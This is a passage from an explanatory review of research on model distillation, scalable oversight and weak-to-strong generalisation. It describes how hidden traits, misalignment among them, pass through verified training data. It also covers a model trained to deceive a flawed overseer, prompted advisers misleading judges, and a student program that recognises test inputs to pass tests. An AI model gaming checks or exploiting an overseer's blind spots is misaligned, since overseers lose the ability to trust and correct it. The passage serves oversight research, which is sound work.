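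Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested Schulman's account directly. In their replication, a small Qwen model's accuracy on facts it already knew peaked at 93 per cent, then fell by about 15 points as it learned new ones, but didn't fall when training contained only known facts. They then taught the model which country each of many invented places belongs to. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. If the harm came from learning to answer without knowledge, both kinds should have caused it, because the model knew neither. With a million new facts, the realistic names reduced accuracy on real places by up to 39 points, and the codes reduced it by at most 4.

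Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar things. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece makes the model more likely to say that Milan is there too. This is strong evidence about why models forget, but it does not affect much of Schulman's argument, because their test measures mistakes about things the model used to know and Schulman was also concerned with invented answers about things it never knew. Kang and colleagues tested the second case, and their results support him.

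Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, applied the idea to ordinary training conversations. They split each answer into separate claims and questioned the student, Qwen3 4B, about each one. They then removed the claims it couldn't recall consistently, about a fifth of the claims that required knowledge. After training, the student wrote biographies of 500 people.

| Answers used for training | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
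|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| The student's own answers | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| The student's own answers, after fact-checking | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
| Original answers without claims the student couldn't recall | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

These figures imply that removing unfamiliar claims reduced unsupported claims from about 9,000 to 2,000. The removal also halved the number of supported claims, mostly because the student refused to write about half of the people. Becker and colleagues describe this as a more cautious policy rather than better recall, which seems right. For an obscure person, refusing is usually better than writing a biography that is two-thirds invented.

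### Copying the manner without the ability

A student model learns a teacher's style more easily than its facts because every training example demonstrates the style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT, but more targeted tests showed little progress on tasks that the training data barely covered. The students had picked up ChatGPT's fluent, confident manner, and the raters had mistaken it for knowledge. Song and Zheng still cite the work as a warning that a student can closely imitate a teacher's style without acquiring its competence.

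Later successes in distilling reasoning have weakened the broader pessimism that this result encouraged. The students that Cetin and colleagues trained on DeepSeek-R1's explanations improved on mathematics and science tests. These tests had definite answers, so graders could not have mistaken style for ability. The difference probably lies in what carries over from one example to the next. A student can learn how to split 17 × 24 into two easier products from thousands of other multiplications, but it can learn where Brandt studied only from a text about Brandt. Some of the gain may also come from abilities the student already had, as with the Qwen students that improved when their teacher had read the solution to a different problem.

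A better teacher doesn't guarantee a better student. Song and Zheng describe experiments on distillation during pre-training, with the student's size and amount of training text fixed. Improving the teacher helped at first, but beyond a certain point it made the student worse at predicting new text. With more training, the student could benefit from a different teacher. A developer who picks the teacher with the highest benchmark score may therefore pick the wrong one for a small student.

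### Traits that leave no visible sign

The strangest way in which a correct teacher can mislead a student involves neither facts nor style. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered it and called it subliminal learning, in a paper of the same name. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with animal preferences:

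1. A prompt tells the teacher that it loves a certain animal, such as owls.
2. The teacher continues 30,000 sequences of numbers. A filter removes anything that isn't a correctly formatted list of numbers, and 10,000 sequences go into the training set.
3. A student that starts from the same model fine-tunes on these sequences. A control student trains on numbers from the same model without the prompt.
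4. The researchers ask both students for their favourite animal.

The student trained on the teacher's numbers names the teacher's favourite animal more often than the control does. Cloud and colleagues found the same effect when the teacher wrote code or chains of reasoning, and when the trait was misalignment, or behaviour that conflicts with what developers intend.

Van der Weijden and colleagues also tried other preferences. A Qwen2.5 student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for the control. But the effect varied. Preferences for elephants, dogs and tigers went down in Qwen instead of up. Gemma showed a weaker effect than Qwen, and Ministral 8B almost none. Chess moves also transmitted preferences, though less strongly than numbers. The preferences were hard to detect in the numbers themselves. Given one sequence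 from a panda-loving teacher and one from the control, a simple classifier would identify the right one about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

Cloud and colleagues explain the effect with a theorem about teachers and students that start from the same parameters. Its core is easy to derive for a student that minimises squared error. Suppose that acquiring the trait changes the teacher's parameters by a small amount $\Delta_T$. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$, where $J$ contains the slopes of the output with respect to the parameters. One small training step towards the teacher's output changes the student's parameters by $\Delta_S$, where $\eta$ is the step size:

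$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T,\qquad \Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ \ge\ 0$$

The second expression can't be negative, so the student never moves against the direction the teacher moved, whatever the input was about. If the models start from different parameters, $J$ is no longer the same for both, and this is no longer guaranteed.

A model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, shows how this can happen. Suppose its answer about animals depends on $a$, its answer about numbers depends on $a+b$, and both parameters start at 0 in the teacher and the student. Training the teacher to like owls raises its $a$ to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. When the student learns to match that number output, gradient descent raises both of its parameters to 0.5. The student has then acquired half of the teacher's liking for owls from training only on numbers.

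The theorem covers one small step, but real training takes many large ones, so the theorem doesn't predict how strong the effect will be. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the effect mainly to the student learning a single direction in its internal activations, and reports it only when training updates a small set of added parameters. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also found it when they updated all of the parameters.

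Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between different base models. Tang and colleagues show that transfer doesn't require a shared starting point, although sharing one makes a large difference. They trained many pairs of small models on number sequences and counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among these students |
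|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The typical gain between unrelated models was small, but it reached 61 points for one pair with different starting parameters and data order. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) adds that transfer between models is possible when the prompts cover many subjects, as they do in most ordinary training data.

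### Why checking the answers doesn't help

A verifier removes wrong answers, but a correct answer leaves the teacher many choices. It can calculate 17 × 24 as 340 + 68 or as 240 + 168, and explain either in many ways. If a trait makes the teacher choose one correct version slightly more often, a filter for correctness keeps that difference. Tang and colleagues found that small differences in frequency can be enough to pass on a trait. They replaced the numbers in a harmless model's sequences with random draws that matched only how often the biased teacher used each number. In Pythia, these sequences still passed on 40 to 92 per cent of the teacher's preference. In OLMo they passed on only 5 to 36 per cent, so the order and context of the numbers must also matter there. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which traits survived faithful paraphrase,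 so rewriting the text doesn't reliably remove them either.

These findings point to a risk in self-distillation, where the teacher and student are the same model and conditions are best for transfer. An unmodified copy of the student has no distinct traits to pass on, but a prompt can give it some, as the instruction to love owls did. The student may then learn any change the prompt makes to the teacher's behaviour, including side effects unrelated to the solution. The risk is greater if the teacher is a specialist fine-tuned separately from the same base model, because it may have picked up habits that nobody tested for.

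Training on the student's own text doesn't prevent this. Tang and colleagues had students continue passages of ordinary text while a biased teacher supplied token probabilities as corrections. They removed any text that mentioned the animal, but the preference still passed to the student, and in fewer training steps than with numbers. Inspecting the text wouldn't reveal the bias, because the student wrote the text and the bias was in the teacher's corrections. When the researchers also excluded animal names from those corrections, transfer fell sharply but didn't stop. The second row of Becker and colleagues' results shows that using the student's own text doesn't close the knowledge gap either, because a model's own answers include its false beliefs.

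Kaplan and colleagues used a related method that does protect existing knowledge. They froze a copy of the student early in training and penalised the student for moving away from the copy's token probabilities while it learned new facts. This cut the loss of accuracy on known facts from 15 points to about 2, and the student still learned almost as many new facts. The frozen copy is useful as a teacher because it resembles the student, not because it knows more.

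Rewarding admissions of ignorance addresses the knowledge gap more directly. Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposes a score of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an expression of uncertainty and a negative score for an error. If an error costs $c$, answering pays only when the student's chance of being right exceeds

$$\frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c=3$, the student should answer only if it is more than 75 per cent sure. Kang and colleagues tested a similar rule, with 2 points for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and their model learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining also scored −3, it guessed. The rule also corrects excessive caution, because a student that withholds a correct answer misses the reward. But it requires a verifier that can recognise errors, and it has no effect on unrelated traits.

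Choosing a teacher from another model family reduces the transfer of traits, at least on Tang and colleagues' evidence, but it can widen the knowledge gap. The two models are trained on different data, so more of the teacher's claims will be new to the student. A developer can combine the two precautions by taking answers from an unrelated model and removing the claims the student can't recall.

Neither precaution reveals whether the teacher has a hidden trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a way to look for one without knowing what it is. The suspect teacher writes several datasets for unrelated tasks, and the developer trains a fresh copy of the same base model on each. The tasks change the copies' parameters in different ways, so whatever the changes have in common probably comes from the teacher. These shared changes could also include harmless habits,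 such as a preferred format, and someone still has to work out what they do.

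## What does this show about supervising systems when nobody holds the answer?

Almost everything described so far depends on a known answer. Scalable oversight concerns tasks without one, so experiments with ground-truth teachers seem to leave out the problem it is meant to solve.

Researchers can respond by hiding the known answer from the supervisor and using it only at the end to measure how well the supervision worked. Alternatively, they can try to build a teacher that knows more than its student without being given the answer.

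### Hiding the answer from the supervisor

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a kind of experiment called sandwiching, in which a model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a procedure:

1. Researchers choose a task on which a model knows more than most people but less than experts, and doesn't reliably use what it knows.
2. Non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model. They may question it, train it or use any other technique, but they may not consult the experts or anything the experts have written.
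3. When the non-experts are satisfied, the experts judge the result.
4. The researchers improve the technique and repeat the experiment. They are looking for a technique that works at the first attempt, because on a real task there would be no experts to point out a failure.

Cotra used medical advice as an example. GPT-3's training data included far more medical research than any doctor has read, along with a great deal of outdated or wrong material. Cotra asked whether people without medical training could get the model to give only sound advice without consulting a doctor or a medical book. Doctors would grade the advice at the end, but their knowledge would not be used to produce it.

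Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in 2022 with a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant. Participants could talk to the assistant but not train it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One group answered questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. Another answered questions from QuALITY about stories of roughly 5,000 words. These stories take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and participants had five minutes per question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

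| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Assistant alone, answering directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Assistant alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People questioning the assistant | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Combined answer of four people questioning the assistant | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People who questioned the assistant did about ten points better than the assistant's best result, and much better than people alone. They learned to trust it on single facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. On exam questions, they often asked a separate true-or-false question about each option, restarting the conversation in between to expose inconsistencies. On the stories, they asked for a quotation and searched the text for it. A person can do this without having time to read all 5,000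 words, so a supervisor can check part of an answer without knowing the answer.

Participants were worse at judging whether their answers were right. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, their combined answer had the highest possible confidence, 99 per cent, but only 81 per cent of those answers were right. Some participants had accepted false claims because they sounded plausible. Overconfidence is a serious weakness in a method of oversight, because a supervisor without an answer key has only the stated confidence to rely on.

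The experiment was also easier than real oversight, because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn what kind of questioning worked. Even so, their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first half and the second. Bowman and colleagues also left out one of the five participants in each group, because these two scored 84 and 89 per cent without help and so were hardly non-experts. They had reason to exclude them, but this made it harder to see cases where the assistant doesn't help.

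The figures come from a model that is now several generations old, so the design is now more useful than the results. But the design requires tasks where experts know more than the model, and such tasks become harder to find as models improve.

### Putting a weaker model in the human's place

Sandwiching experiments with people take weeks to set up. A faster variant, artificial sandwiching, replaces the non-expert with a weaker model. A small model might judge a debate between two larger ones about an exam question, or a model that can read only short texts might question one that has read a long document. Once researchers have a working setup, they can test a new technique in hours.

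Two chat assistants of different sizes may differ only in ability. If so, the small one does best by asking the large one for the answer and accepting it, which involves no oversight. To study oversight, researchers therefore have to add a conflict, for example by telling one debater to defend the wrong answer.

A deeper objection is that the experiment no longer tests whether the large model learns what its supervisor wants. A person who asks for help with a speech has to explain what the speech should achieve, and a capable model can still misunderstand. A multiple-choice question requires no such explanation, because everyone wants the correct option. Artificial sandwiching can still be useful, since getting facts out of an unreliable model is also part of oversight. But a good result on exam questions is no evidence that the same technique would help a model understand what someone wants.

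Success may also mean only that the model wasn't trying to deceive its supervisor. One experiment dealt with this by rewarding deception. It trained Llama 2 7B to give clues in a simplified version of the word game Codenames, where a clue should lead a partner to as many good words as possible before the partner picks a bad one. A program with a deliberate flaw acted as overseer, and a version without the flaw served as a reference. The model's reward was

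$$R=R_o+\alpha\,(R_o-R_r)$$

where $R_o$ is the overseer's score, $R_r$ is the reference score, and $\alpha$ determines how much the model gains from clues that only the flawed overseer likes. When the overseer ignored one of the four bad words, setting $\alpha$ to 0.375 cost about 0.65 good words per clue, but the overseer's score fell by only 0.05. An overseer who looked only at its own scores would hardly have noticed.

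The researchers then made the model name the words it was aiming at, so that the overseer only had to judge whether the partner would pick them. A loss of about 0.3 words now required a more serious flaw and an $\alpha$ of 0.75. In another version, a second model pointed out dangerous words, which made up for an overseer that failed to look for them. Neither technique helped when the overseer's final judgement was biased. This kind of help can find things for a supervisor to judge, but the supervisor still has to judge them correctly.

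### Measuring whether honesty pays

Researchers usually measure an oversight method by how often the supervisor ends up with the right answer. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) shows why this can mislead. In its tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time, so a judge that believed whatever the model told it would be more than 90 per cent accurate without supervising anything.

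Their alternative, the agent score difference, compares what a model gains by arguing for the truth with what it gains by arguing for a falsehood:

$$\text{ASD}=\log p_\top-\log p_\bot$$

Here $p_\top$ is the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after a model has argued for it, and $p_\bot$ is the probability that the judge gives to the false answer after the model has argued for that one in a separate conversation. If the two are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is 0.29. For the judge that believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is 0, as it should be. The researchers need to know the true answer to calculate the score, but the judge doesn't need to know it.

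Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 grade-school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one plausible wrong answer. GPT-4o mini judged arguments from stronger models, some of which had a calculator. To avoid infinite values, they used squared errors instead of logarithms, which makes the score equal to $2(p_\top-p_\bot)$.

| What the judge had to go on | Score | Implied gap between $p_\top$ and $p_\bot$ |
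|---|---|---|
| Debate between two models (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | 0.68 to 0.71 |
| The problem alone | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| One argument from one model | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| Conversation with one model (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.14 to 0.18 |

Debate did best, though its lead over the judge working alone is modest for a test with 100 questions. Surprisingly, letting the judge question a single adviser made lying almost as effective as telling the truth (last row).

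Bowman and colleagues had found that questioning a model helped a great deal. Their assistant made mistakes, but it was trained to be helpful. The advisers in the later test were told to convince the judge of an assigned answer, whether or not it was true. The judges also differed, since one study used people and the other a small language model that could solve many of the problems alone. Even so, the contrast suggests that how much a supervisor gains from questioning a more knowledgeable model depends heavily on whether that model is trying to mislead.

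In debates, Sudhir and colleagues also found a higher agent score difference when the debaters were more persuasive. They take this as a sign that debate may continue to favour honesty as models improve, but the trend rests on five combinations of model and tools. The dishonest models were also ordinary models following a prompt, and they may lie less skilfully than a model with its own reasons to deceive. Finally, the score is an average, whereas a supervisor of very capable systems would also have to prevent rare but catastrophic failures, as Sudhir and colleagues point out.

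### Making a teacher out of copies of the student

All these experiments measure supervision by people or models that lack the answer. The other reply to the objection is to give the supervisor better information. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed to do this with copies of the student, a method they called iterated amplification:

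1. A supervisor receives a question that is too hard to answer directly, and asks a smaller question that would help.
2. A copy of the student answers it. The supervisor asks further questions in the light of the reply.
3. The supervisor combines the replies into an answer to the original question.
4. The student trains to give this combined answer directly, without the smaller questions.
5. The improved student answers the parts of still harder questions.

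A second model learns to imitate how the supervisor splits questions and combines answers, so that people don't have to do this for every training example. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes $\text{Amp}(M)$ for a person who answers questions with access to a model $M$. Training repeatedly makes $M$ imitate $\text{Amp}(M)$. As in self-distillation, the teacher is the student with additional material, and the student learns to do without it. Here that material is the student's own answers, whereas self-distillation needs someone to supply a solution.

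One task that Christiano and colleagues used shows how this can work. A table sends each number from 1 to 64 to another number, and the goal is to find where a given number ends up after many steps. Suppose the table sends 5 to 12, 12 to 40, 40 to 7 and 7 to 31, and the supervisor can look up one entry at a time but can't follow a long chain.

The student first learns to answer one-step questions from single entries that the supervisor looks up. To find out where 5 goes in two steps, the supervisor queries the student for one step from 5 and gets 12, then for one step from 12 and gets 40. The student trains on the two-step question and its answer, 40, along with many similar pairs, until it can answer two-step questions directly. Four steps then take two questions, because 5 goes to 40 in two steps and 40 goes to 31 in two more. After six doublings, the student can answer questions about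 64 steps, although the supervisor has never used more than two questions at a time.

Errors double as well. Let $\delta$ be the chance that training leaves the student with a wrong answer where the combined answer was right. If errors are independent, the chance that an answer is right after $m$ doublings is

$$(1-\delta)^{2^{m+1}-1}$$

because each answer needs two correct answers from the level below and must itself survive training. With $\delta$ at 0.1 per cent, the student is right about 88 per cent of the time after six doublings. With $\delta$ at 1 per cent, it is right only 28 per cent of the time. The supervisor could reduce this by splitting a question in two ways, for example eight steps as four and four or as two and six, and comparing the results. That would catch accidental errors but not a misconception that affects both.

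Christiano and colleagues tested the student on five such tasks, including finding the distance between two points in a network. It learned nearly as fast as a student trained on correct answers, with about twice as much computation per question. Training on correct answers required tens of millions of examples, while amplification needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, since splitting a question is much simpler than solving it. The researchers used the correct answers only for comparison, so the experiment also depended on known answers to measure its success.

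But a purpose-written program split the questions, and on these tasks its splits were always valid. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real-life questions. If a city asks whether to build a tram line, a supervisor might ask about the cost, passenger numbers and alternatives, and get three correct answers. But if nobody asks how long the main street would be closed, the conclusion may still be wrong, and the student will learn to reach it directly.

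No outside measure would reveal the omission. Christiano and colleagues note that the method's only standard for a good answer is implicit in how a person combines the parts, which usually involves values as well as facts. The student therefore learns to overlook whatever the supervisor regularly overlooks.

When they announced amplification for OpenAI, Christiano and Amodei compared it to debate, because both let people indirectly supervise tasks they can't do or judge themselves. In a debate, the smaller questions are answered by a debater who has a position to defend. Amplification instead uses independent copies of the student, which don't have to defend a final conclusion, but it has no opponent to point out what the supervisor forgot to ask.

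### An overseer that knows what its student knows

A teacher can be better informed than its student about most things and still fail to supervise it, because the student may know the one fact that matters. Arbital's *Informed oversight* sets out the problem for a strong agent B that rewards a weaker agent A. B wants to promote some value $U$, and gives A's action $y$ the reward $B(y)$. This works if $B(y)$ is what the page calls an efficient estimate of $U(y)$ relative to A. In other words, A must be unable to predict how B's estimate will be wrong. One way to write the condition is

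$$\mathbb{E}_A[B(y)]=\mathbb{E}_A[U(y)]\quad\text{for every } y \text{ open to A}$$

where $\mathbb{E}_A$ is the average that A expects, given everything it knows. If this holds, A can do no better than to pursue $U$. If A can find an action for which the left side is higher than the right, it earns more by exploiting B's mistake.

Greater intelligence doesn't guarantee that the condition holds. Suppose a student has to write an original poem and copies one from a forgotten magazine. A teacher that is a far better poet may still give the poem full marks because it has never seen the magazine. The student knows that the poem deserves no credit for originality and can predict that the teacher will overrate it.

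This differs from the advantage that informed teachers have had so far, which is knowing something the student doesn't. Informed oversight requires that the student know nothing relevant that the teacher doesn't. On a problem such as 17 × 24, a teacher with the answer meets both conditions, at least for the final result, because nothing the student knows could make 398 correct. In programming, the second condition can already fail. If a student writes a program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored results, the tests pass, and a teacher that reads only the test results cannot detect this.

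An overseer might refuse to reward any action whose benefits it can't see. Suppose an agent that protects a computer network has learned to recognise a subtle sign of intrusion. If the overseer doesn't understand the sign, it won't reward the agent for acting on it. The agent then has no reason to use what it knows, and the overseer loses much of the benefit of having a capable agent. The overseer could instead reward unexplained actions because they have usually worked out well, but it would then also reward a harmful one that looks the same, and so lose control over the agent.

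Amplification might help, because its overseer consists partly of copies of the student and can ask them what they know. *An overview of 11 proposals* describes a version in which $\text{Amp}(M)$ also inspects $M$ whenever the model being trained changes. But a model may act on knowledge that it doesn't report when asked. Bowman and colleagues made the same point about their own experiment, where participants could learn only what the assistant would say in reply to direct questions. They thought that better incentives or tools for examining a model's internal workings might reveal more.

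### What could take the place of the solution?

DeepMind's conversational training used only mathematics and programming problems, which all come with a solution or a set of tests, unlike a conversation about whether to change careers or break a promise to a friend.

Some of these conversations are easier to judge than others. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that empirical AI safety research is easier to evaluate than conceptual research, because people evaluate conceptual arguments mainly by thinking about them, which is a comparatively weak check. It proposes automating empirical research early and using it to test and improve evaluation methods, which could then help with conceptual research. Conceptual research would therefore depend on methods whose success researchers had measured on other kinds of work.

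Written principles are the simplest substitute for a solution. A developer could put rules such as "be honest" and "respect the user's right to decide" in the teacher's prompt, and tell the teacher to explain where the student's answer falls short. In a similar method, Constitutional AI, language models generate training data from a list of principles written by people (cited in Ye and Benton, 2026, *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*).

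Principles have an advantage over solutions in conversation because they can't give away the answer. If the teacher tells the student to be honest, the student still has to work out what honesty requires in the case at hand. But the teacher has to work it out too. If a user wants help with a wedding speech that leaves out the groom's earlier marriage, one teacher might judge the omission dishonest and another, given the same principles, might judge it tactful. No verifier can settle the matter, so the teacher's interpretation of the principles also determines the reward, and any bias it has toward a confident or pious tone will affect what the student learns.

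A rubric also states how much each quality counts towards a mark. Ye and Benton tested rubrics on two tasks that have no correct answer. Qwen3 8B wrote 1,000-word stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments for proposed research projects on AI alignment. Claude Opus, a much stronger model, stood in for a human expert and gave each text a detailed written judgement and a score.

Using the expert's scores throughout training would cost too much, so a copy of the student scored the texts. The researchers trained the student against this proxy until the expert's scores stopped rising, then collected new expert judgements, used them to improve the proxy, and continued training. They compared this with training directly on the expert's scores, which raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. The table shows what share of this improvement each method recovered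 and how many times fewer expert judgements it needed.

| How the proxy learned to mark | Stories (Qwen3 8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Same instructions as the expert | 8% | 39% |
| Rubric written by the expert | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | about 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on the expert's judgements, smaller sets | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
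| Fine-tuning on the expert's judgements, largest set | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

The rubric helped the weaker model, Qwen3, a good deal but was no better than plain instructions for the stronger one. Nearly all of Qwen3's benefit came from the first rubric, before any revisions. The expert had written the rubrics after reading ten texts along with its own marks and the proxy's, and the researchers had selected those that agreed best with the expert. Fine-tuning on many examples passed on the expert's judgement, but careful wording alone evidently did not.

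The expert's written judgements were also more useful than its scores for training the proxy. A proxy that learned only to predict scores stopped being useful within 200 steps of each update, because the student found texts that the proxy overrated. A proxy trained on the written judgements stayed useful for much longer, and adding the scores made no difference. This is encouraging for teachers that supervise in words, since a human expert may find it easier to explain what is wrong with a plan than to score it consistently.

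Ye and Benton say they address a shortage of expert time rather than a lack of expertise. Their expert was an oracle teacher, so the percentages measure how well a student learned to meet Claude Opus's standards, and a reader might judge the stories differently. Opus's own scores for the same story typically varied by four or five points out of 100. Training for too long directly on the expert's scores made the student's texts too similar, and the researchers had to decide for themselves when to stop. They also tried only two tasks and repeated each method once or twice at most. The results make it more plausible that a few expert judgements can be enough to train a student well, but they assume that the expert's judgement is good.

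A simulated user with a hidden goal would again give researchers something to check. This answers the objection to artificial sandwiching, because a small model would receive a goal in its prompt and the large model would have to discover it. For example, a simulated user asks whether to take a better-paid job in another city. Her prompt says that she cares most about living near her father, who is ill, but that she won't mention him unless the conversation turns to her family. The teacher, unlike the student, can read this prompt.

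If the student recommends the job because of the salary, the teacher can tell that something is missing and suggest that the student ask her what would keep her where she is. The teacher can again leak too much, because mentioning the father would do the student's work for it. *Sherpa* is a partial precedent with the roles reversed, since its teacher had to infer the students' preferences. But those students also had problems to solve, so the researchers could measure success by the answers.

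Researchers could test whether the student takes account of a user's goal by having several simulated users ask the same question with different goals. A student that gives them all the same advice hasn't found out what they want, while one that asks about their circumstances and advises them differently has learned part of what a good adviser does. This part doesn't require anyone to know in advance which job the user should take.

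Someone still has to judge whether the advice would serve the goal. The teacher knows that the woman wants to be near her father, but not whether refusing the job would leave her too short of money to look after him. The prompt also doesn't establish whether a goal deserves support. If another user secretly wants to take the job to get away from debts to a friend, a reward for satisfying hidden goals will train the student to help him do it. Researchers could include such users and reward the student for objecting, but they would first have to decide which goals it should object to, which is often what people disagree about on moral questions.

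## What changes when the teacher knows less than the student?

Written principles, rubrics and hidden goals all give the teacher more information. Research on weak-to-strong generalisation instead accepts that the teacher will make mistakes.

### Measuring a student against its own ceiling

Burns and colleagues set the pattern for this research at OpenAI in 2023, with models from the GPT-4 family. Their experiment has three steps:

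1. A small model, the weak teacher, trains on correct labels. It then labels a new set of examples and gets some of them wrong.
2. A large model, the student, trains on the weak teacher's labels and never sees the correct ones.
3. A second copy of the large model trains on correct labels. Its accuracy serves as the ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do with perfect supervision.

The ground-truth teacher survives only as a yardstick, like the experts in sandwiching. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the student's progress from the weak teacher's accuracy towards the ceiling:

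$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak teacher}}$$

If the weak teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 75 per cent and the ceiling model 90 per cent, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that only reproduces its teacher's answers scores 0, and one that falls to 57 per cent scores −0.1. PGR measures how much of the gap between teacher and ceiling the student closes, so a student can score well and still make many errors. The student with a PGR of 0.5 gets one question in four wrong, compared with one in ten for the ceiling model.

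Burns and colleagues tried three kinds of task. On 22 language datasets, converted to yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2. In chess puzzles, students sometimes recovered 40 per cent or more from teachers not much smaller than themselves, but almost nothing from the smallest ones. When the task was to predict which of several ChatGPT replies people prefer, which is the job of a reward model, students recovered only about 10 per cent, and rarely more than 20. This result is the most worrying, because developers train assistants against reward models.

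None of the tested remedies worked on every task. One was to close the gap between teacher and student in stages, with the small model teaching a slightly larger one, which then taught the next. This helped in chess, but only a little on the language tasks and not at all with reward models. Reward models recovered roughly 10 to 20 points more when the student first trained to predict the text of the replies, without seeing which ones people preferred.

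The most successful remedy on the language tasks was the confidence loss, which lets the student hold on to its own answer. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, write the target that the student trains towards as

$$(1-\alpha)\,w+\alpha\,h$$

Here $w$ is the probability the teacher gives "yes", $h$ is the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1, and $\alpha$ is usually 0.5. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.9. Ordinary training would pull the student towards 0.3. With the confidence loss, the target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, so the student becomes less sure but doesn't change its answer. Burns and colleagues report that the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent for the largest student and the smallest teacher.

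With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the target never favours the opposite of the student's rounded answer, so the loss preserves the student's mistakes as well as its knowledge. The loss probably made the smaller students slightly worse for this reason, since they had less knowledge to preserve.

### Why the student can beat its teacher

A large model trained on a great deal of physics can already tell whether a statement about magnets is true. The labels only have to show that the developer wants it to judge truth, and a set with many mistakes can still do that. On this view, the weak teacher brings out an ability the student already has, much as almost any reasoning teacher brought out Qwen's ability in competition mathematics.

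Burns and colleagues found some support for this in the student's internal activations. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, on correct labels for several language tasks. The probes were right 72 per cent of the time on the original model and 78 per cent after the model was fine-tuned on the weak teacher's labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82 per cent. The weak teacher's flawed labels had therefore made the correct answer easier to read from the student's activations.

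GPT-4's training text probably contained material much like these tasks, which could make its ability unusually easy to bring out. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with an image model trained without labels. Its teacher, the much older AlexNet, classified 56.6 per cent of images correctly. The student reached 64.2 per cent against a ceiling of 74.9 per cent, a PGR of 0.42.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) proves a version of this explanation for two-layer networks. It assumes that pre-training has already narrowed each task to a small set of directions in the student's input, and shows that a weak teacher's outputs are then enough to find the right one. The result depends heavily on that assumption and was tested only on synthetic data.

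The student uses its ability, even though training rewards agreement with the teacher, partly because the teacher's mistakes are hard to learn. Larger students agreed with the teacher's errors less often than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to imitate them. A small teacher may misjudge a long sentence because it loses track of the subject. A larger student doesn't lose track, so it may find no simple pattern in the sentences the teacher got wrong.

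Burns and colleagues tested this with simple classifiers on a set of science questions, comparing two kinds of weak label that had the same accuracy but different artificial errors. The student became much more accurate than its labels when the errors were random, but it hardly improved on its teacher when the errors came from a classifier that used a subset of the student's own features, so that the student could reproduce them exactly. This is again the difference between random and systematic errors, but it also shows that whether an error is systematic depends on the student, because a student can only copy a pattern it can represent.

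In an extreme test, the researchers made the weak teacher's verdict trivial to copy by adding it to every question, in a sentence of the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence loss, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with it.

Future models may be very good at predicting what people will say. A student trained on human labels could then easily learn to give the answer a person would give, including the mistakes. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their results may look better than they should because nobody had trained GPT-4 to predict the output of small models.

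### When more labels make the student worse

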